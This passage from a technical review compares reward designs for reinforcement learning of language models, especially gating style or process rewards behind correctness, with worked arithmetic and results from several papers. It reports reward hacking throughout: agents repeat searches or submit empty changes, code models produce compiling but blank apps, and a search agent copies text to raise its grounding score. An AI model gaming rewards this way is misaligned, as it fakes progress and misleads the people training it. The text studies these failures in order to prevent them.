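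The paper proves that VeriGate's advantages don't change if the policy raises or rescales all the step credits for a problem equally, but this doesn't cover padding a single output. Suppose one failed attempt has two steps and another has four, and every step scores 0.9. The credits are 1.8 and 0.9 for the short attempt, and 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the long one, with an average of 1.95. Both steps of the short attempt are below the average, and the first two steps of the long one are above it. Training would push the policy toward the opening of the longer attempt even though its steps are no better. The gate limits this incentive to problems where every attempt fails.

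### Reward-model scores within fixed bands

HERO, a method from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses a reward model on right and wrong answers alike but never lets it change their order. The reward model scores whole outputs, not steps. For each problem, HERO separates the outputs that the verifier accepts from those it rejects, then rescales the scores within each set so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With u as the rescaled score, the reward is

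$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments on easily checked problems, α and β are both 0.05. Rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so even the best-looking wrong answer scores far below the worst-looking right one.

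Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 such problems, after a short round of supervised training. The table gives average accuracy on four ordinary math benchmarks and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched on HardVerify-Math.

| Reward | Four benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
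| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Bands, accepted answers graded | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Bands, rejected answers graded | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Bands, both graded | 62.0% | 73.2% |

A weighted sum of the verifier and reward model scores was hardly better than the verifier alone, whereas the bands improved both results considerably. This comparison nearly tests a sum against a strict order, but the bands also put the reward model's scores on a fixed scale, which may account for some of their advantage. If the sum used raw scores, which can differ by several points between outputs, the reward model could outweigh the verifier even at a small weight.

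HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, the bands reached 60.8% and 69.4%, still above the best sum. With it, the reported results were 1.2 and 3.8 points higher. But the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor, which GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cancels. Unless the implementation applies the weight after normalization, the gains must have another cause, such as chance differences between training runs. The averages over eight random seeds on the four benchmarks don't show how much results vary between training runs, because the seeds affect only the sampling of answers from a trained model.

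Grading only the accepted answers amounts to a correctness gate on the reward model's scores. This gate added 0.9 and 3.0 points over the corresponding run with no grading, which reached 59.4% and 62.2%. Grading only the rejected answers added 2.0 and 6.2 points, about twice as much.

One reason is that grading rejected answers produces a training update even when every attempt fails. Another is that some rejected answers are correct. In a sample of 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based verifier that Tao and colleagues tested accepted only 68.4% of the correct ones. A correctness gate gives a correct answer in an unfamiliar form the same reward as nonsense, while HERO can rank it above the other rejected answers.

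The narrow bands limit the reward model's influence only when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers. If the verifier rejects every answer, group normalization removes the effect of the band's width, just as it removes the effect of a format bonus's size, and the reward model alone determines the training signal.

That is a risk because the reward model is easy to exploit. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems using only its scores, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. HERO didn't collapse when trained on hard-to-check problems, but its advantage over the reward model alone shrank from 5.6 points to 1.7 on the four benchmarks.

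## Experiments with gates in code training

Code offers more automatic checks than mathematics, and most of them come in a natural order. A program has to parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass a test. Code can be readable or unreadable at any of these stages, but readable code that doesn't work is of little use. A developer can therefore reward a program for how far it gets instead of adding up separate scores.

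*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this two years before GRPO appeared. Its reward has four tiers, which the last column shows rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

| Result | Reward | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −1.0 | 0 |
| Compiles but crashes | −0.6 | 0.20 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 | 0.35 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | 1 |

Each program gets exactly one of these values, so nothing can make up for a failed test. The drawback is that failing one test earns the same reward as failing them all.

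Le and colleagues trained on the difference between each program's reward and the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always picking its most likely next token. If the baseline program crashes, a program that runs but fails a test gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes it more likely even though it is incorrect. Training on the raw rewards instead lowered performance more than any other variant they tried. They attribute this drop to the heavy penalty on every incorrect program.

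GRPO's group average has a similar role, but it doesn't determine how much reward a failed program should get. In the earlier group of eight programs, one is correct and five run but give a wrong answer. Suppose the other two don't compile. With these tiers, the advantages are +2.27 for the correct program, +0.02 for those that run but fail, and −1.19 for those that don't compile. After rescaling, a program that runs but fails gets a reward of 0.35, just above the one-third at which training starts to favor wrong programs in this group.

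With one attempt per problem, the complete method solved 2.69% of APPS, a collection of coding exercises and competition problems. A fine-tuned model nearly eight times as large solved 1.82%. But Le and colleagues also trained a second model to estimate how each token affects the outcome, and they repaired failed programs at test time, so the result doesn't show how much the tiers alone contributed.

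### An agent that learned not to finish

Sun and colleagues trained a software agent whose outcome reward also has tiers, from −2 for never submitting to 10 for a patch that passes the tests. They compared adding the small turn rewards unconditionally with a gate that, by their description, adds them only if the agent submits an actual change.

The agent was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which could run shell commands, edit files, search the web and submit its work. It first learned from about 3,000 recorded runs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO for up to 100 steps on 457 tasks built from real GitHub issues. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 other issues, averaged over three random seeds.

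| Training | Submitted | Submitted a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Sum, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Sum, 50 steps | 12.4% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Sum, 75 steps | 9.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gate, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 50 steps | 79.0% | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

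When the rewards were summed, the total kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent repeated the same shell command to search the files until it ran out of turns. A valid shell command earns the full 0.4 for its turn, so these searches earned as much reward for that turn as any useful action. In one run, the agent spent most of its early turns looking for code whose location was already in the issue. In another, it listed folders and printed settings, which was harmless but did nothing to fix the bug.

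The gate stopped this collapse, but most of the 93.8% of runs that submitted had made no changes. Only 22.4% of all runs at that point submitted a change, while about 71% submitted without one and earned no turn rewards. The agent had mostly learned to get −1 for submitting without changes instead of −2 for not submitting, a difference that comes from the outcome tiers. The share of submissions that contained a change fell from 41% before reinforcement learning to 24%.

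Sun and colleagues summarize the gate's results on this test as 93.8% submissions and 23.8% changes, but the first figure comes from the checkpoint at 75 steps and the second from the one at 25. By step 100, both rates had dropped, and the agent submitted changes less often than before reinforcement learning. This decline was not visible in the rewards measured during training, which were still increasing.

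The agent also didn't get any better at fixing bugs. It solved 0.2%, or one issue in 500, the same as at the start. DeepSeek-V3 solved 16.4% with the same tools, which shows that many of the issues were solvable. On a second test, with 50 Linux kernel crashes, the gate raised submissions from 22% to 86% and submitted changes from 12% to 42% by step 75, but the agent didn't fix any of the crashes.

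### Where to put the threshold

Sun and colleagues also varied the outcome needed to open the gate. A threshold of −2 lets every run collect turn rewards, as in the plain sum. A threshold of −1 requires any submission, 0 requires a submitted change, and 10 requires a solved issue. Lower thresholds led to collapse more often, and with −2 both submissions and changes fell to zero after 75 steps. The threshold of 10 avoided collapse, but submissions and changes increased more slowly than with −1.

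These four descriptions all assume that a score exactly at the threshold opens the gate, which helps resolve the discrepancy between the formula and the prose. If the formula were right, a threshold of 10 would withhold the turn rewards even from a solved issue, because 10 is the highest possible score.

The run with a threshold of 10 is especially useful because it has a true correctness gate. The agent hardly ever solved an issue, so it hardly ever received turn rewards and had to learn from the outcome tiers, but it still improved. The benefit in the main experiment may therefore come more from removing turn rewards where they did harm than from giving them elsewhere.

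For a policy that almost never succeeds, a gate at an earlier stage is more practical than one at correctness, because some attempts can pass it. But the earlier gate also rewards whatever else happens in those attempts. With the threshold at 0, the agent has a reason to submit something, but also a reason to wait until the last turn, since each extra turn can add to the reward.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the program passes

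A correctness gate is easier to use when the policy already solves a fair share of the problems. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which averaged 50.4% on the benchmarks they used. The model writes out its reasoning and then a program. Their reward is

$$R = f + c + c\,m$$

where f is 1 if the output has the required format, c is 1 if the program passes every test, and m is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The format reward is outside the gate. A well-formatted program earns 1 if it fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes.

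The reasoning score comes from a separate reward model. To train it, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write a line of reasoning for each problem, then produce better and worse versions of it. The better versions might remove a redundant step or clarify a transition, while the worse ones might contain a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher.

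The judge is not very reliable. On 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that the researchers had checked by hand, it preferred the sound one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger general model, scored 63.7%, so the task is hard. But a policy rewarded by such a judge has many opportunities to raise its reward without reasoning better.

Fan and colleagues compared the gate with a plain sum, f + c + m, and a soft gate, f + c + qm, where m is the reasoning score and q is the share of tests passed. Suppose one well-formatted program passes nine of ten tests and has a perfect reasoning score, while another passes all ten but has a reasoning score of 0.

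| Rule | Failing program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft gate | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Hard gate | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If both programs have the required format, a failing program can't outscore a correct one under any of these rules, and only the sum allows a tie. Even so, the hard gate did best and the plain sum did worst on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, over 500 training steps.

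This experiment shows the same problem as the earlier example of policies X and Y. The sum ranked single outputs almost correctly, and the soft gate ranked them entirely correctly, but the policy could still earn reasoning points on problems it failed. Fan and colleagues add that reasoning scores for incorrect programs are noisy. When all the programs in a group fail, the soft gate lets this noise affect the update, while the hard gate leaves only the format reward.

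Under the plain sum, the reasoning score climbed to almost 1.0 within 50 steps while benchmark performance stagnated. With the hard gate, the reasoning score rose gradually and stayed moderate. Some of this difference may come from how the score was logged, which doesn't affect the benchmark results. If the logged score counts failing programs as 0, its average can't exceed the share of programs that pass.

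Among the experiments in math and code, this is one of the most direct comparisons of a gate with a sum. The model, the tests and the reasoning score stay the same, and only the rule for awarding the score changes. However, Fan and colleagues gave the reasoning score the same weight as correctness in all three versions, so a sum with a smaller weight might have done better. They also show the results only as training curves for one model on one benchmark.

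### Why rewarding correct programs can produce more of them

The gated score adds nothing to the tests' distinction between correct and failing programs. It mainly distinguishes correct programs from each other. In these experiments both the reasoning and the pass rate improved, although such a score could have improved the reasoning alone.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | Average |
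|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.4% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| Tests and format | 85.9% | 86.7% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Tests, format and gated reasoning | 90.9% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 58.5% |

The average covers nine scores, including stricter versions of two of these tests and the three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench.

One explanation is that a program can pass its training tests with reasoning that fails elsewhere. Fan and colleagues give the example of a program that has to recognize perfect squares. The model trained without the reasoning score didn't consider negative numbers, and its program passed the basic tests but failed the stricter ones. The model trained with the score considered negative inputs first. Rewarding sound reasoning among correct programs could therefore help the model on problems where flawed reasoning doesn't produce a correct program.

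The gate also keeps training going on easy problems, because differences in reasoning quality still separate the programs when a whole group passes.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The reported percentages are consistent with a LiveCodeBench test of 166 problems, with the gated model solving 46 and the model trained without the reasoning score solving 39. That seven-problem difference accounts for nearly half of the 3.6-point gain in the average, because the average gives each LiveCodeBench difficulty level as much weight as a whole benchmark. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same reward model and gate raised the number of problems solved from 54 to 60.

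The method also worked on math, although the reward model was trained on programming problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks with the gated score and 48.0% without it. Accuracy on MATH-500 was identical. On AIME, the model solved two more of the 30 problems with the gated score, which accounted for about two-thirds of the average gain.

The choice of reward model matters even when only correct programs can earn its score. When Fan and colleagues kept this gate but replaced their reward model with a general-purpose one, performance on LiveCodeBench was lower. They suggest that a model trained on finer differences in reasoning gives more useful feedback.

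Fan and colleagues also combined the gate with the tiers that Le and colleagues had introduced. After 400 steps, the model trained on the tiers alone solved 40 of the 166 problems, the one trained on the gated reasoning reward alone solved 42, and the one trained on both solved 45. On the hardest problems, the combination solved five, two fewer than the gated reward alone. Fan and colleagues conclude that the signals complement each other. They may, since the tiers distinguish between failures and the gated score distinguishes between successes, but differences of two or three problems are too small to establish it.

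### A reward for running, with and without separate normalization

The GDPO experiments also included code, but they don't test the effect of a gate, because every run required a correct program for the length reward. NVIDIA's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. One pair of runs, with GRPO and GDPO, rewarded the share of tests passed and added a bonus for short outputs if the program passed every test. A second pair added an ungated reward of 1 for any program that ran without a compilation or runtime error.

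With GRPO, the extra reward raised the average share of tests passed on three of four test sets, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and lowered it by 0.7 points on the fourth. With GDPO, it lowered the average on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Programs with errors became less common under both methods. On the CodeContests set, their share dropped from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO, but the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%.

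A program that avoids crashing doesn't necessarily give more correct answers. Normalizing the rewards separately may have given the reward for running more influence than it had in the plain sum, which would explain why GDPO lost some correctness. No training run gave this reward only to correct programs, a restriction that would have made the reward redundant, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

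### Clean code without a gate

Style is a more natural candidate for a correctness gate, since a program can pass its tests and still be a mess. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained models with a reward for clean code but used an ordinary weighted sum:

$$R = 0.2f + 0.3c + 0.5s$$

Here f is the format score, c is the share of tests passed, and s is the quality score. As in the example with outputs A to D, style has half the total weight, more than correctness.

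The quality score comes from a program that combines existing code checkers with new ones. It looks for unused variables, unsafe handling of passwords, slow loops, missing error handling and similar faults. Each fault adds between 0.5 and 10 points to a total W, depending on its severity, and the score is 1/(1 + W). A program with no faults scores 1, and a single minor fault worth 1 point lowers the score to 0.5. Removing that fault can add up to 0.25 to the reward, nearly as much as the 0.3 for passing all the tests instead of none.

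Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems, many of which involved improving clumsy code. They trained each model with and without the quality reward, then compared the two versions on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality without | Quality with | Tests passed without | Tests passed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
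| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

People confirmed the improvement in quality for the Qwen model. They saw pairs of programs in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and judged the one from the model with the quality reward to be better written in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This preference makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to satisfy the checkers.

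However, one program from the quality-trained model computes a hash of its input and never uses it. The raters also judged only how good the code looked, and they compared only outputs of the Qwen model, whose correctness had improved. A heavy style reward without a gate apparently did not harm that model.

The OLMo model's share of tests passed, however, fell by 0.088, more than a quarter of its earlier value. This contradicts Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness. The two changes together still raised the summed reward, because the lost tests lowered it by 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026 while the cleaner code raised it by 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037.

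If quality counted only in proportion to the tests passed, the reward for these two components would be c(0.3 + 0.5s). Assuming that quality is the same on passing and failing programs, the OLMo model trained without the quality reward would average about 0.21 and the one trained with it about 0.16, so the gate would have favored the model that passes more tests. It is unknown whether training with the gate would have produced such a model, because Robeyns and Aitchison did not train a gated version. The weakest of the three models has the most failing programs on which to earn quality points, so the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic, but a chance difference between two training runs could produce the same result.

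### When nobody has written tests

Some programs have no automatic check for correctness. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to build small web apps, such as dashboards and forms, from descriptions. A compiler can check whether the code is valid, and a linter can flag suspicious or untidy lines, but neither can check whether the app is what the user asked for.

When the reward came only from the compiler and the linter, the model learned to write a short skeleton with a header and a few labeled input fields, followed by repeated or meaningless text. About 74% of its apps compiled, but the skeletons displayed a blank page, and another model's ratings of the apps stopped improving.

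Yang and colleagues fixed this by adding a score from a language model that rates the code on whether it does the task and is likely to look good. Both validity and quality then improved. A second score, from a model given a picture of the page, helped with layout and spacing but wasn't essential. They combined the signals in a weighted sum, with a large penalty for code that doesn't compile. They ran most configurations only once.

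A gate on compilation would not have prevented the blank pages, because the skeleton compiles and would also receive the linter's reward. To exclude it, the gate would have to depend on the language model's judgment of whether the app does its task, and that judgment is easier to exploit than a good set of tests.

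## What published recipes and a training log show

Developers who publish a training recipe usually describe the reward they chose without comparing it with the alternatives. Four such recipes show what developers choose. *Magistral* (2025) presents the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, trained on math and code. Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer financial questions. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, built models that reason in Cantonese. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia.

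The table leaves out small reward terms for length and language. The last column shows where the reward for a well-formed wrong answer falls between the lowest and highest rewards.

| Recipe | Bad format | Good format, wrong answer | Good format, right answer | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Pang and colleagues | −2.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 12.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0 or 0.1 if wrong, 0.8 if right | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
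| Cheng and colleagues | 0 | Up to 0.5 | Over 0.5, up to 1.0 | Up to 50% |

Three of the four recipes have a format gate, which gives a badly formatted output the lowest reward even if its answer is correct. None has a correctness gate, so a wrong answer can still get some reward for its presentation.

### Small rewards for good format

Mistral's format check requires an output to begin with a thinking tag and contain exactly one pair of these tags. After the thinking, a math answer must be in a box and a program in a marked code block. An output that fails any of these conditions gets 0 and is not graded further. One that meets them gets 0.1, plus another 0.9 if the math answer is right or the program passes all of 20 randomly chosen tests. Excess length can lower the score by up to 0.1, and keeping the problem, the reasoning and the answer in one language adds 0.1. A correct, well-formed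 output therefore scores at least 0.9, while a wrong one scores at most 0.2.

Mistral also keeps the effect of the 0.1 format reward small during training. Like *TRiMS*, it divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch instead of the group's. As a result, if every answer in a group is wrong and half the outputs have the right format, format has only a ninth of the influence that correctness has in a group where every output has the right format and half the answers are right.

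In a separate experiment, Mistral compared this method with the usual division and with no division, and found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how much longer the outputs became. This result is milder than Wang's collapse, probably because a capable model soon learns the format and earns the 0.1 every time.

Pang and colleagues' rewards are spaced almost like Mistral's, since adding 2 to each and dividing by 4 gives 0, 0.125 and 1. They look harsher because even a well-formed wrong answer gets −1.5, but adding a constant to every reward makes little difference in their training method, a variant of PPO. They also leave out of each update any problem on which the attempts were all right or all wrong, so format is never the only thing that varies among the attempts at a problem.

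A language penalty subtracts 0.5 from an output if neither Chinese nor English makes up at least 80% of it. So a well-formed wrong answer in mixed languages gets −2.0, the same as a badly formatted one in a single language.

Pang and colleagues did more to make the correctness reward reliable. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones so that the policy couldn't get 2 points by guessing a letter. When their rules reject a long answer, a language model checks it again, because a fixed rule can reject a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

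The reward from Zhu and colleagues looks like a gate but is nearly a plain sum. It starts with 1 for an answer that matches the reference exactly. If the answer is right, a format violation costs 0.2. If the answer is wrong, a valid format earns 0.2, and an output that at least has answer tags earns 0.1. Zhu and colleagues describe the penalty on right answers as a way to prevent reward hacking. But apart from the 0.1 for partial effort, the same rewards come out of 0.8c + 0.2v, where c is 1 for a right answer and v is 1 for a valid format:

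| Output | Their rule | 0.8c + 0.2v |
|---|---|---|
| Right, valid format | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, invalid format | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, valid format | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, invalid format, answer tags | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, no answer tags | 0 | 0 |

The sum still ranks every right answer well above every wrong one because the format weight is small. Calling the 0.2 a penalty in one case and a bonus in the other adds no protection.

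### A bonus for the right language, or a multiplier

Mistral and Cheng and colleagues both wanted a model to reason in the user's language, but their rewards give this very different weights. Mistral gives a bonus of 0.1 to every well-formed output in the user's language, and 0.9 for a right answer. A policy that always switches languages can therefore gain reward by staying in the user's language, as long as its accuracy falls by less than about 11 percentage points.

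That was apparently enough for the languages Mistral used. On translated versions of AIME 2024, its larger model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than in English. Mistral suggests that constraining the reasoning language may be the cause, although the model showed a similar gap before reinforcement learning.

Partway through training, Cheng and colleagues' larger model solved 63.1% of a set of math problems in English and 38.4% of the same problems in Cantonese. If switching to English would close that gap of almost 25 points, a bonus the size of Mistral's couldn't keep the model in Cantonese.

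They made language a multiplier instead:

$$R = m\,g\,(0.5c + 0.5a)$$

Here c is the score for the task, and a is the average of three auxiliary scores. The gate g is 1 if the output starts with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. For a question in Cantonese, m is 1 if the output is in Cantonese, 0.1 if it is in Mandarin-based written Chinese, and 0 if it is mostly in Latin letters. Too many simplified characters also lower m, because Hong Kong uses traditional characters.

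Cheng and colleagues say they didn't average language in with the other auxiliary scores because the policy could then have reasoned in the wrong language whenever that helped it find the answer. As one of four scores in the average, language would have made up only an eighth of the reward, while half depends on the task.

The multiplier strongly favors language over correctness. If the auxiliary average is 0.8, a policy that answers everything correctly in written Chinese earns 0.09 per output, while one that answers everything wrong in Cantonese earns 0.40. That priority may be right for a project whose purpose is a model that thinks in Cantonese, but it shows that multiplying by a condition protects only what the condition measures.

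The auxiliary scores matter much less to the project than the task does, but together they get the same weight. One counts words that suggest a step in an argument, from a list of 40 terms. The other two depend on the lengths of the reasoning and the summary. Among outputs in Cantonese, a wrong answer gets at most 0.5 and a right one always gets at least slightly more, so the order condition barely holds when the task score is 0 or 1. But raising the average auxiliary score by 0.1 adds as much to the average reward as raising accuracy by ten percentage points.

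After an earlier stage of training, the smaller model left the reasoning block empty in 64.5% of its outputs. Cheng and colleagues therefore made the format gate reject blocks that are empty or contain only a placeholder such as "none" or "no reasoning", which a check for the tags alone would have accepted.

### The four example outputs under two recipes

The four outputs for the sum from 1 to 20 show the difference between a small reward for format and a large one for presentation. The comparison assumes that all four include a reasoning block, stay within the length limit, and use the question's language. It uses the earlier style score in place of Cheng and colleagues' auxiliary average.

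| Output | Content | *Magistral* | Cantonese recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right, plain | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| B | Right, but no box | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | Wrong, polished | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| D | Wrong, no box | 0 | 0.25 |

Mistral's gate rejects B and D because they have no boxed answer. The Cantonese gate checks only the reasoning block, so both outputs pass and receive their style points, though B gets no credit for its answer if the verifier can't extract it.

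Both recipes rank A first. But after GRPO's usual normalization, C has an advantage of −0.27 with Mistral's rewards and +0.65 with the Cantonese ones. The second recipe makes the polished wrong answer more likely, even though it scores below the right one, because C is still well above the group's average. (Mistral's division by the batch's standard deviation would change the size of the −0.27 but not its sign.)

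### What the results of the recipes can establish

All four projects report large gains. Mistral's larger model went from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone. Its final score is 2.6 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but the two companies started from different models and used different data, so the difference isn't evidence about their rewards.

Neither Pang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tried a different reward. Pang and colleagues compared their full method with reinforcement learning alone, which tests the effect of the earlier training on financial texts and worked answers. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 85.0% with the full method and 77.8% with reinforcement learning alone. Zhu and colleagues removed their rule for choosing how many documents to retrieve, and accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 38.9%. In a separate test, they removed a rule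 that halves the weight of low-confidence attempts, and accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 38.4%.

The Cantonese models come closer to testing one part of the reward, the language multiplier. In the smaller model's run, the multiplier rose to nearly 1.00 on every kind of task except programming, where it stopped at 0.76. Since it measures the language directly, this is fair evidence that the policy learned to use Cantonese. No run used an additive language reward, so it is unclear whether the multiplier was necessary.

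Accuracy also improved despite the heavy auxiliary weight. The larger model's benchmark average went from 64.2% to 73.2% and the smaller one's from 59.2% to 62.8%. All three auxiliary scores are capped, and a policy can probably reach the caps quickly, after which only the task score can improve. However, some of the gain may come from easier parsing. Before this stage, only 10% of the larger model's benchmark answers were the bare option letter that the instructions required, and the parser looked for the letter at the start. Cheng and colleagues ran each size once, apart from failed attempts, so these results can't show how much each factor contributed.

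### A search agent whose reward rose while accuracy fell

Verma describes in more detail a reward that failed and the gate that replaced it. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers questions by searching over several turns. When Verma rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose and then leveled off around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter search agent.

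Verma first changed the answer reward from a strict match to F1 word overlap, so that a partly right answer could earn partial credit. This helped training but didn't teach the agent to search well. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one reads the documents it finds and the other answers from memory, and Verma expected only the first to cope with unfamiliar facts. The next reward therefore had five components, the same ones that Verma later normalized separately:

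| Component | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Overlap with the reference answer | Adds 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved text | Adds |
| Cost | Number of tool calls or turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similar or repeated searches | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed tool calls | Subtracts |

The total was a weighted sum, so an answer could be wrong and still earn the full reward for grounding and avoid every penalty. Verma's log shows what happened:

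| Step | Training reward | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Outputs far too long |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | After doubling the length limit |

The exact-match figures are approximate averages. In the main text, Verma says that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Verma also describes an agent that searched a lot, but the table shows about one search per question.

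Searching only once fits the reward better, because each additional search can lose points, while copying a phrase from the first document raises the grounding score whether or not the phrase answers the question. This strategy would do poorly on questions that need two facts from different documents, so exact match would fall. Verma doesn't report how much each component contributed to the 0.50, so this reading of the log is plausible but unconfirmed.

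If each answer is either fully right or wrong, and policy X is right 26.8% of the time and policy Y 19.9%, X earns 0.069 more per answer on average from a reward of 1 for correctness. When auxiliary rewards are added to that, Y scores higher overall once its average auxiliary reward is more than 0.069 above X's. A modest improvement in grounding or a few avoided penalties could make up that difference.

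A long answer that contains the right name can also get a fair F1 score without being an exact match, so some of the drop in exact match may reflect wordier answers. The training reward comes from the training questions, while exact match comes from held-out ones. The divergence in the log is a good reason to suspect reward hacking, but the evidence would be stronger if held-out F1 had fallen too.

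### The gate Verma used instead

Verma argues that smaller weights would only have changed which shortcut the policy took, and therefore replaced the sum with

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,a, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

where F is the F1 score and a is the combined auxiliary score, with the penalties subtracted. The function Fσ(F) is known as SiLU or Swish. It has no parameters to learn and serves here only to turn an F1 score into a multiplier.

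The table below lists the gate's values. The third column compares each one with the value for a perfect answer, and the last column shows what multiplying by F1 alone would give.

| F1 | Gate | Share of the value at F1 = 1 | With F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 7% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 24% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 43% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 64% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 100% | 100% |

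The sigmoid adds very little. It rises only from 0.5 to 0.731 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so the gate is nearly linear. A developer could multiply the auxiliary score by F1 and get almost the same reward after adjusting the weights.

The change from a sum to a gate matters much more. An answer with no overlap now gets 0, however well grounded it is. In the example, Y can overtake X only if Y's auxiliary score on its right answers is at least 0.47 higher, nearly seven times the margin under the sum. The gate makes the incentive toward the bad solution much weaker, but Verma overstates the effect in writing that it removes that solution from the landscape.

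The gate also rewards partly right answers. If the reference is "12 May 1975" and the agent answers "14 May 1975", two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67. The wrong date still gets about 60% of the auxiliary reward that a perfect answer would get. With an auxiliary score of 0.5, an answer with an F1 of 0.75 earns 1.005, slightly more than a perfect answer with an auxiliary score of 0.

The gate also applies to the penalties, so an attempt with an F1 of 0 loses nothing for repeated searches or malformed calls. A perfect answer with an auxiliary total above −1.37 still scores higher than such an attempt.

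### Does the gate have to be smooth?

Verma recommends a smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, while a hard one makes the updates unstable near the threshold. The first half of this argument is mistaken. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO and PPO, never differentiate the reward. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes output y and R(y) is the reward for it, the average reward changes with the model's parameters θ as follows:

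$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The derivative on the right is of the output's log-probability. The reward only multiplies that derivative, so it can come from a smooth formula, a table or a program that prints 0 or 1. The average reward is differentiable in θ in each case, because the probabilities change smoothly even when the reward doesn't.

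Outputs consist of whole tokens, so replacing one word makes the F1 score jump. Applying a smooth function to the score doesn't remove the jump.

The smooth gate does provide graded credit. If two answers both have an F1 of 0.5 but auxiliary scores of 0.4 and 0, Verma's rule gives them 0.62 and 0.50, so training favors the better-grounded one. A hard gate that opens only at an F1 of 1 gives both 0.50. The extra information could help a lot if the agent rarely finds the complete answer. But the F1 term outside the gate already distinguishes between partly right answers of different quality, so the smooth gate only adds guidance about the agent's behavior.

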